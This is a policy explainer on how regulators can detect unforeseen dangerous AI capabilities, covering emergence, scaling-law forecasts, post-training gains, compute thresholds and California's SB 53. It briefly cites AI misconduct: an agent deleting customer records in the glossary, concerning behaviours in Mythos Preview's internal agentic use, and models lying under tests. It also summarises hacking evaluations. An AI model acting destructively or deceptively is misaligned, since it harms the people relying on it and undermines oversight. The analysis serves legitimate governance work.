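# How regulators can identify dangerous AI capabilities that developers did not foresee

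## What regulators need to know, and why developers cannot simply tell them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable built so far. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Governments have started to regulate these models because they could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by breaking into computer systems without human help. To act in time, regulators need to know what the most capable models can do, including those not yet released. They also need to know who can use these models, what safeguards are in place, and what has already gone wrong.

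Companies often do not know what dangerous capabilities their own models have, or learned of them only recently, because of how they make these models. Regulators therefore cannot always find out by asking them.

### How a frontier model comes by its abilities

A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that set the strength of the connections in a large network. Training is the process that sets these numbers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey to which over 100 experts contributed, describes this process in stages.

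Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text, code and images, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, software shows a language model a passage, has it predict the next word or piece of a word, measures the error, and adjusts the weights to make the prediction slightly better next time. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, such as giving a correct answer in mathematics. Finally, they connect the model to other software (a chat window, web search, tools for running code), put it to use, and keep adjusting it.

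Developers choose a model's training data, objective and amount of computing, but they do not specify each ability it will or will not have, such as finding flaws in a web browser. They do aim at broad skills, and a company that rewards a model for working code expects better code. But staff find out only afterwards which particular abilities come with those skills and how strong they are. They cannot identify these abilities by inspecting the model's weights, because what it has learned is spread across so many weights that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output. Such models are "grown, not built", according to *AI governance challenges part 1*, an explainer for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations.

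Aircraft engineers start from a specification, such as carrying a certain number of passengers a certain distance, then calculate what wing will meet it and use test flights to confirm the figures. Drugs are a closer comparison to AI because their side effects can surprise their makers, but a drug company still seeks approval for a stated use at a stated dose, so its trials test a fixed question. A general-purpose model has no stated use, and Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, judged it nearly impossible to test for everything such a model might be good at. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet offer anything comparable for AI.

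So the abilities of a model are a matter for discovery, and the rules that govern the discovering rely on a small vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm | Finding an unknown flaw in a hospital's software and writing the program that exploits it |
| Capability evaluation | A structured test of what a model can do, run to find out whether it has a given capability | Testers build a practice network, tell the model to break in, and record how far it gets |
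| Elicitation | The effort made during a test, through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training, to bring out the most a model can do | A model fails a long calculation, so the tester gives it a calculator and more time |
| Internal deployment | Use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not it is ever released | Engineers have a new model write the company's own code months before any customer can try it |
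| Open-weight model | A model whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can run or alter it without the developer seeing | A student downloads a model and retrains it at home to answer questions it used to refuse |
| Incident | An event in which an AI system caused harm or met a legal definition of a reportable failure; the definitions differ by law | An AI agent with orders to tidy a firm's files deletes its customer records |
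| Near miss | An event that could have become an incident but did not | The agent issues the delete command, and a permission setting blocks it |

Elicitation is the least familiar of these terms and causes the most trouble. A poor test result can mean either that the model is weak or that the tester did not try hard enough, and an outsider cannot easily tell which.

### Three ways foresight fails

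A new model can turn out to have abilities that nobody planned. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a clear example. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack; its hacking skills came from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic (2026) said it formed Project Glasswing, a joint effort with other large companies to secure critical software, because of capabilities it had "observed" in the model. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's testers worried most about the model's ability to turn software flaws into components of an attack and then join them into a complete attack. In tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, the model carried out multi-stage attacks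 on vulnerable networks when given network access and explicit instructions. Two years earlier, the best available models could barely finish beginner-level exercises.

This kind of ability had been expected, but not at this level. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that skill at writing and debugging code carries over to finding vulnerabilities. The level exceeded even estimates that the AI Security Institute had recently raised, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The distinction is useful to regulators because testers can prepare for a kind of ability they expect, even if they are wrong about when it will arrive.

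Abilities that nobody has listed are harder to detect. Kolt, a legal scholar, writes that some researchers suspect current systems have a "capabilities overhang", meaning abilities that can go undetected because people observe only the ones they test for. Kolt also cites a model that went from failing logic and mathematics questions to near-perfect accuracy only because its developers trained it for longer. Overall error tends to fall smoothly as models grow, but Anderljung and colleagues list specific skills that seemed to appear suddenly, including modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real or result from how people measure them. Either way, a regulator who learns of a skill only after the jump faces much the same problem.

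Developers can also fail to foresee the capabilities of a model that has been in use for months, even though its weights may not have changed. Users found that asking a language model to reason step by step made it markedly better at solving problems. A model with a calculator and a search engine outperforms the same model without them; Anderljung and colleagues compare it to a carpenter, whose abilities depend on the tools available. Customers can strengthen a model in one field by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data. Developers can let it compute for longer before it answers. An evaluation therefore covers a model together with the tools and techniques available at the time of the test, and it goes out of date as these improve.

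Users also discover behaviours that developers miss, because so many people are trying things. The free version of ChatGPT gained a million users within five days of release, and together they tried far more prompts than OpenAI's engineers could have thought of. Years after OpenAI first deployed GPT-3, one user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction, a harmless flaw that nobody had known about. Internal use can also reveal unexpected behaviour. Before Anthropic let Mythos Preview work widely as an agent inside the company, it put the model through a new 24-hour review. The most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

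The last failure is that fewer people may be able to foresee what a training method will do. A researcher who designs a method has some idea of what it should improve, but fewer people have that idea if AI systems propose the method, write the code and run the experiments. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. These sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that recent breakthroughs had shocked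 researchers.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence for Mythos Preview. Mills's sources are anonymous, and a researcher's shock does not prove that automation caused it. Amodei describes a growing danger, but does not say that Anthropic's staff have already lost track. If the trend holds, though, a regulator who interviews a company's best engineers will learn less from them each year, however candid they are.

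### Hidden capabilities and unknown capabilities

Most discussions of "transparency" confuse two problems. A capability can be hidden, meaning that the developer knows of it and the regulator does not, or it can be unknown to everyone, including the developer. Bengio and colleagues draw much the same distinction between "information asymmetries" and "gaps in scientific understanding", and they point out that closing the scientific gaps would leave the asymmetries in place.

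Developers know things that outsiders do not, including what data went into a model, what safety problems arose during development, how the model scored on internal tests, and what internal safeguards the company has. Some of their reasons for not disclosing this are legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets and security. Two researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that in many cases companies had not put internal safeguards in place. Staff could check this in an afternoon, but a regulator cannot find out unless someone is required to disclose it.

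A duty to disclose is the right tool for facts like these, although developers can still leave things out. Anthropic's model documentation and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A regulator can specify in advance what these documents must contain and send someone to check.

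Disclosure cannot reveal capabilities that a developer doesn't know about, even if the company answers every question truthfully. Testing helps, but it can only show that a model has a capability, not that it lacks one. The Centre for Future Generations illustrates this with lying. If a model lies even once in a hundred tests designed to tempt it into lying, testers know that it can lie. If it never lies, they know only that it did not lie in those hundred situations. Testers also don't know how many capabilities there are to find, so they can't tell whether they have found them all.

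A badly designed duty to disclose could even make matters worse. If a company must report every dangerous capability it knows of, and each report brings delay or expense, it has an incentive not to look very hard. Companies therefore also need a duty to search for these capabilities, and someone outside the company needs to search too.

Capabilities can move from unknown to hidden. Before Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, no one knew the full extent of its hacking skill. After the tests, for a time, only Anthropic and those it chose to tell knew. Disclosure rules can shorten the period when only the developer and those it tells know about a capability, but not the period before the developer discovers it.

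### From a 2023 white paper to law

Anderljung and colleagues were the first to state the problem in full. Their paper has 24 authors, from universities, policy institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It describes three difficulties. First, dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. Second, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, because users keep finding ways around the safeguards. Third, models proliferate because people copy, steal, imitate or publish them. In February 2023, Meta gave researchers who applied access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them online. Stanford researchers then spent under $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although researchers later found that the imitation fell short of the original.

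The unpredictability makes the other two difficulties worse. A developer cannot build a safeguard against an ability it has not noticed, and it may learn only after a model's weights are public that the model should have stayed private.

The paper proposes three building blocks: an ongoing, expert-led process for writing safety standards; visibility for regulators through registration, mandatory reports, audits and whistleblower protection; and a means of securing compliance, which could range from voluntary certification through fines to licensing. It compares a licence to deploy a model with the approval a drug needs before sale, and a licence to develop one with the special certificate that American law requires for experimental aircraft. It argues that licensing suits only the highest-risk activities, and warns that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology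 and that regulation can entrench the largest firms. It also concedes that its definition of a frontier model was too imprecise to put into a statute.

Lawmakers have made more progress on visibility than on standards or licensing. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California is now working out how to apply its law, SB 53, and Ziosi argues in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the state's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice under the AI Act commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. Progress on standards is only partial, since developers typically write their own safety frameworks. The three state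 laws do not cover licensing.

### Where information can reach a regulator

A regulator has several channels to draw on. In the order in which a model's life reaches them, they are:

1. Before and during training, a developer can register what it is building, usually because the run will pass a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a rule applies. Officials learn that a model is coming and very little about what it will do.
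2. Once there is something to test, capability evaluations by the developer, a contractor or a government institute reveal the abilities that someone thought to test for.
3. During internal deployment, the company's monitoring records and its own staff can show how the model behaves over long stretches of real work. So can outsiders on the premises: Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving a team of "embedded evaluators" ongoing access much like an employee's.
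4. At release, safety frameworks and model reports carry what the developer had to disclose or chose to.
5. After release, monitoring of use can pick up new techniques and new kinds of misuse. For an open-weight model, the developer sees none of what people do on their own machines.
6. When something goes wrong, or nearly does, incident reports, near-miss reports and investigations can expose abilities that every earlier channel missed.
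7. At any point, audits and whistleblowers can give officials grounds for believing or doubting what the developer has told them.

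## Why forecasts of AI capabilities fail

Regulators and developers both want to know what a new model will be able to do before the developer commits tens of thousands of chips to months of training. Developers can forecast how accurately a model will predict the next word of a text, and these forecasts work very well for planning a training run. But nobody has a dependable way to tell in advance whether the model will be able to take over a computer network.

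### What a scaling law predicts

Loss is the error a model makes in predicting the next piece of text, averaged over a large sample that it has not seen before. It falls along a smooth curve as developers spend more computation on training, and researchers call the formula for such a curve a scaling law. In its simplest form it is:

L(C) = E + A / C^α

L is the loss, and C is the computation used in training, counted in arithmetic operations. E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain even with unlimited computation, because text is never fully predictable. A sentence that begins "She opened the" could go on in hundreds of ways. Researchers estimate the positive numbers A and α from the results of smaller models. A sets how much reducible error there is, and α sets how fast it shrinks. If α were 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation would remove about 11% of the remaining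 reducible error.

A company can train a series of small models, fit a curve to their results, and extend it to predict the loss of a much larger model. Developers use such curves to decide, for example, how much text to use for training a model of a given size.

But loss is an average over all the text in the sample, including recipes, football reports and tax law. Very little of that text takes skill at attacking software to predict, so a model could become far better at such attacks while its loss hardly changed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), a study from New York University, gives this averaging as one reason loss is a poor guide to performance on particular tasks. Two models with nearly the same loss can also differ substantially in what they can do, according to research cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

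### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities, which they called "emergent", appeared suddenly as models got larger. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, when their scores rose sharply. The examples in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) include multi-step reasoning, specialised coding, and translation after seeing only a few samples. If abilities really appear this way, no one can predict them from tests on small models.

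Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at another more likely. The model then completes the whole task with probability p^10. A tester who gives credit only for a finished task sees the right-hand column of this table:

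| Success at each step | Success at all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a task has ten independent steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes the whole task less than 3% of the time. A model's accuracy per step can therefore improve steadily from 30% to 70% while its score on the task stays close to zero, and then the score rises sharply as accuracy improves further. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results using measures that give partial credit, most of the curves became smooth.

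Something similar seems to have happened in a test of multi-step reasoning in Korean. In *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025), researchers compared 19 models and found that scores stayed near zero, then rose suddenly. They then used the smaller models' results to predict how the larger models would perform on each step. The predictions were accurate for every intermediate step and failed only at the last, which was simple division. The researchers attribute this to errors accumulating over the earlier steps.

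The reply left open whether some jumps are genuine. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two multiple-choice exams turned sharply upward once loss fell below a certain point, even on smooth measures such as the probability a model gives to the right answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes on several smooth measures. According to that paper, Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed that some jumps might be genuine.

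Chance may also make capabilities hard to forecast. Training starts from random numbers, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) varied only those numbers, keeping the data and settings the same. With some starting points, ability grew steadily with scale, and with others it jumped. The study used toy models and partly reset language models because training a large model many times costs too much. For the same reason, a developer trains its largest model only once. If chance matters at that size, forecasters can at best use small models to estimate how likely the large one is to have a given ability.

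All-or-nothing scoring is a crude way to measure what a model has learned, but it is often the right way to measure danger. An attacker who gets through nine stages of a break-in and fails at the tenth has usually stolen nothing. Harm can therefore arrive abruptly even if every underlying skill improves smoothly, and the last small gains matter most. Raising the success rate at each of the ten stages from 95% to 99% raises the chance of completing the whole attack from about 60% to about 90%.

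Attackers can also try again. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a single attempt succeeds about a third of the time, but at least one of five independent attempts succeeds about 88% of the time. A human accomplice can do any step the model fails at, in which case the danger comes sooner than the table suggests.

Regulators can borrow a method from Schaeffer and colleagues by testing the steps of a task separately and tracking improvement on each. Developers' safety plans already depend on a version of this. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how evaluators choose "precursor" abilities that should appear before a dangerous one, test for them, and stop development when they appear. This works only if the dangerous ability requires the precursor, and if the precursor appears early enough in training for someone to notice it before the dangerous ability appears.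 These assumptions seem safe in some cases. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can hide a complicated backdoor in a program. But Barnett and Thiergart judge that, in general, nobody can yet rigorously justify either assumption.

ExploitBench, a test built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, shows how much warning the method might give. It divides the work of attacking a browser's JavaScript engine into 16 abilities, from triggering a known flaw to running the attacker's own code. Cheng and colleagues report that every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress on the intermediate stages. Mythos Preview reached the top stage on 21 of 41 flaws. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so a regulator using this test would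 have had about two months' notice. However, the test wasn't released until after the announcement.

### Predicting task scores before training

Researchers have tried to use scaling laws to forecast particular skills. They usually predict a model's loss from the computation used to train it, then predict its score on a task from the loss.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly with scale, as such forecasts require. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend. Small changes in the set-up could also affect the trend. On a test of common-sense questions, one research group's models followed a clean curve and another group's did not, although both groups had trained on some of the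 same text. The groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. Lourie and colleagues add that better techniques may overcome some of these difficulties.

Later work is more encouraging. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the intermediate stage and fitted a curve directly to test scores:

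−log Q = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy, from 0 to 1, and C is again training computation. A and α are new constants, fitted separately for each test. The left side is zero for a perfect score and grows as accuracy falls. Researchers at Apple fitted the curve to smaller models and used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. Their predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average across 12 tests, and by 5.6 points on the least predictable test, a set of school mathematics problems. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* reports similar precision from a neural network trained to continue the curves of other models. The network's average error was 1.99% on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for a standard formula.

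These results are useful to developers, but they leave a serious gap for regulators. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves without the runs that scored within five points of random guessing, because such low scores are too noisy. But a forecast of a dangerous capability has to start from low scores, and if every existing model fails at designing a new kind of attack, there is no curve to extend.

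Forecasts of this kind also need either a family of similar models at several sizes or scores from many models on the same test. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* notes that neither is available for a new design or a single training run. The work developers do after pre-training further complicates forecasting. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that models trained with similar amounts of computation vary widely once post-training has brought out their latent abilities. Finally, a skill can be forecast this way only if someone has already written a test for it.

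### Gains that arrive after training

Even a perfect forecast of what a model can do when training ends would miss the gains in capability that people get from it later. Recent measurements show that these gains can be large.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games run by the organisation ARC Prize. In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled that its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, scored poorly on it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced the problem to the software connecting the model to the games. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move, and the other condensed long conversations to fit in the model's memory. OpenAI switched both on without retraining the model, and the score tripled to 38.3%, ahead of the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to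 The Decoder.

The gap in points was even larger for the later GPT-6 Astra. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. With software that preserved its reasoning, it scored 99.9%, and the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepts such settings as long as they were not developed for the test and are available to every customer. That rule is sensible for safety testers too, because attackers can use the same settings as other customers.

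Developers and users also build scaffolds, which are programs that steer a model through a task, for instance by breaking it into parts and checking each answer. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers had AI models build these scaffolds. On one platform, a model's accuracy rose by 0.17, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it used a scaffold it had built itself, and by 0.31 when it used scaffolds built by stronger models. Some of these gains came from exploiting regularities in the test, so gains on real work might be smaller. Still, an old model can become more capable because a different company has released a stronger model that can build scaffolds for it.

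Models also perform better with more computation at the time of use. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI test, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Giving a model more attempts at a coding problem raises its chance of solving it at least once, and Krajewski and colleagues found that extra attempts help more when a model has had more training. A forecast that assumes one attempt will therefore be least accurate for the strongest models.

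Cheap further training can also make a small model competitive. NVIDIA's team won the 2025 ARC Prize competition with a model of only 4 billion parameters, which it had trained on artificial puzzles and then again during the test.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates the combined effect of more computation, better training methods and improvements made after training. The computation used to train the largest models grows four- to fivefold a year, but with the other two factors included, the best models advance as if it grew more than thirtyfold a year. A forecast based on computation alone would leave out more than half of this growth, measured on the logarithmic scale that scaling laws use. The estimate is rough because nearly all the improvements after training that it draws on date from 2022 and 2023.

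Forecasters cannot model the capability gains that come from users. The Centre for Future Generations quotes Amodei as saying that some abilities are discovered only once a million people have access to a model.

### Forecasts and outcomes

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that predicting what the next model could do was "like a fun guessing game for us". A year later, Barnett and Thiergart wrote that forecasters could earn trust by building a track record, but did not yet have one. They also doubted there would be time to build one, because models might go from harmless to dangerous within only a few generations.

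On 7 April 2026, Logan Graham of Anthropic predicted that other companies would release models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview in six to eighteen months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Four months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. A model at that level can devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If Graham's forecast was wrong, it overestimated how long other companies would take, though he was predicting releases and OpenAI had not established that Astra had the ability.

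On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues wrote that they expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available in the next six to twelve months. Anthropic released one, Claude Fable 5, in early June. Whether the forecast was wrong depends on what counts as available. *Behold Mythos!* explains that filters screen requests to Fable 5, and that the system can refuse a request about cybersecurity or pass it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The public can therefore use the model, but much of its hacking skill is behind a filter. It is easy to confuse forecasts of what AI can do with forecasts of who can use it, and regulators need both.

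Cheng and colleagues also quote their earlier prediction about a test in which models steal simulated money by exploiting flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The total stolen had been doubling every 1.1 months, and they expected the growth to level off eventually. For Anthropic's models since Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time has instead shortened to 0.7 months.

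Test scores have also risen faster than past trends suggested. On the first ARC-AGI test, the best general-purpose models took four years to go from 0% to 5%, and then o3 reached 75.7% within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* called the result "surprising". In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems on which the best score was then about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported that month. A regulator who reviewed the test once a year would have found models solving almost none of the problems at one review and nearly all of them at the next.

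Mythos Preview is the most instructive case because Anthropic published so much about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a long report on its abilities and safety, describes a "striking leap" in hacking ability over earlier models. Opus 4.6 had exploited a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. On ExploitGym, a test with 898 flaws in real software, Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times and Mythos Preview 157 times. Forecasters would have struggled to predict this leap from public exploit tests, since none was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it.

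Early signs during training suggested to Anthropic that the model would be very strong in general, so the company held a 24-hour review before using it widely in-house. But Anthropic describes seeing the model's leap in hacking skill only in later testing. The company also admits that, late in its evaluations, it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model.

### What trends can tell a regulator

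Averages over many tests are much more predictable than single scores. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one capabilities index, using a method from school exam design that places test difficulty and model ability on the same scale. A model can be scored without taking every test. Anthropic keeps its own version, built on roughly 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, and says the trend across its past models is steady enough that a real departure should show up.

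The trend in AI capabilities steepened with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Progress in the most recent period was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic placed the change in slope. The company attributes the speedup to specific advances by human researchers, which it will not describe in public, so no outsider could have included them in a forecast.

Even so, the surprise was modest when measured in time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests into an index and found that scores had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A planner who extended the line would have expected hacking ability like that of Mythos Preview around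 November 2026, but it arrived in April. For a government deciding when to hire testers, pass a law or get hospitals to update their software, an error of seven months is painful but tolerable, and much better than having no forecast.

Forecasts that extend a past trend can fail because the rate of progress can change. The British government estimates that AI's hacking capabilities now double every four months, down from every eight, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. At the old rate they would grow almost threefold in a year, and at the new one eightfold. The rate may change again if AI takes over more of AI research. Few tests are hard enough for the newest models, so the most recent part of the trend, which matters most, is also the least certain.

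Trends are much less useful for predicting which hazard is coming, because a single index number averages over differences between capabilities. Epoch AI found clear evidence that Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at writing exploits, but could not tell how much better it was at finding flaws. Organisations that used it reported many more flaws than before, but they were also spending much more on looking. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. In biology, Anthropic's tests showed continued gains in knowledge, yet the model did worse than Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 at getting around the screening meant to stop people ordering dangerous DNA.

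A trend also cannot show which model has a dangerous capability. Claude Opus 4.7 came after Mythos Preview, but Anthropic placed it back on the trend line from before Mythos Preview, so the newer model was not the more dangerous one. In early 2026, an official looking only at the trend could have said that a model able to attack major browsers was probably less than a year away. The official would have needed a report from the developer or a test of the model itself to learn that such a model already existed and which company had it.

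## Which developers must report, and what they must routinely disclose

A regulator can count on reports only from companies that are required to file them, so the first step in building a reporting system is to decide which companies must report. Notice from a developer is most useful before or during training, when nobody knows how dangerous the model will be. This makes it hard for lawmakers to target whoever is building the most dangerous model, as they would like to. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count the choice of companies among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

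Lawmakers mostly use the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model as a proxy for danger. Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. New York's threshold is similar to California's, and a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would add a federal definition, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

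### How to count training operations

A developer can estimate the operations in pre-training from the size of the model and the amount of text:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the software performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count towards N.

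In the other method, the developer multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach, and the running time. If 30,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of that speed, together they perform 10^26 operations in about 96 days.

It is harder to decide which computation to count. Pre-training made up 90–99% of the total when the EU drafted its law, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers have since come to rely on reinforcement learning for reasoning, text generated by other models, and distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. These methods can take a lot of computation, and regulators' counts often leave them out.

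AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute, shows that California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as the original training of any model the developer builds on. If the developer in the example above added 1.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, its model would cross the threshold. But the definition does not mention the operations a large model uses to produce training material for a small one. New York's law at first explicitly covered distilled models. In March 2026, the state dropped that provision, along with a $100 million minimum computing cost, and adopted California's wording.

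### Why lawmakers chose computation

A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips. It can also calculate the figure without deciding what counts as dangerous or how thoroughly to test a model. A very large training run is also hard to hide because it occupies a data centre for months, so chip suppliers, cloud companies and the electricity provider all have some idea that it is happening.

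*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using training compute only as a first filter. Models above the threshold get further scrutiny, such as evaluations and risk assessments, and the results help determine what safeguards they need. This is a sensible use of such a crude measure, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some extra paperwork. However, a dangerous model below the threshold may get no scrutiny at all.

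Developers know the figure early, so the EU requires them to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it. Officials can therefore hear of a model before its training ends. An order by President Biden, since rescinded, also required American developers to report on training above 10^26 operations. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences, on the theory that a small model can be dangerous in a narrow field.

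In California, a company comes under SB 53 as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than 10^26 operations, but it does not have to tell the state that it has started. It may not have to disclose anything about that particular model until the day of release.

### Whether a later, cheaper model is covered

If a company trains one model above the compute threshold and then builds a better one below it, whether the second model is covered depends on whether the legal duties attach to the company or to each model. California's law attaches some duties to the company and some to the model. It defines a "frontier model" as any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, however capable, and a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained one or started to. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous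 year, including its affiliates' revenue.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | Which models it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Only those above 10^26 |
| Publish a transparency report at release | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Only those above 10^26 |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Only those above 10^26 |
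| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Only those above 10^26; reports on others are voluntary |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Any general-purpose model |

Only the last duty in the table therefore applies to the second model. An employee who warns the Attorney General about the model is legally protected, but the company does not have to publish or report anything about it.

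Lawmakers chose to exclude models below the compute threshold. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists this exclusion among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Other changes raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to act on them.

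The EU also classifies models one at a time, so a successor trained with less compute can fall below its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. But the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk on other grounds, including its abilities and its number of users. Officials can therefore bring a dangerous small model under the rules without a new law, but only if they learn about it.

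### How the line erodes

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. If that continues, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take a thirty-sixth as many in two years:

10^26 / 6^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

That is well below both the EU's and California's thresholds. It also makes a training run much easier to hide, since a developer would need only 1,000 of the chips in the earlier example for about 80 days. The sixfold figure is an estimate, and companies keep their best methods secret, so a developer outside the leading group might take longer to get there.

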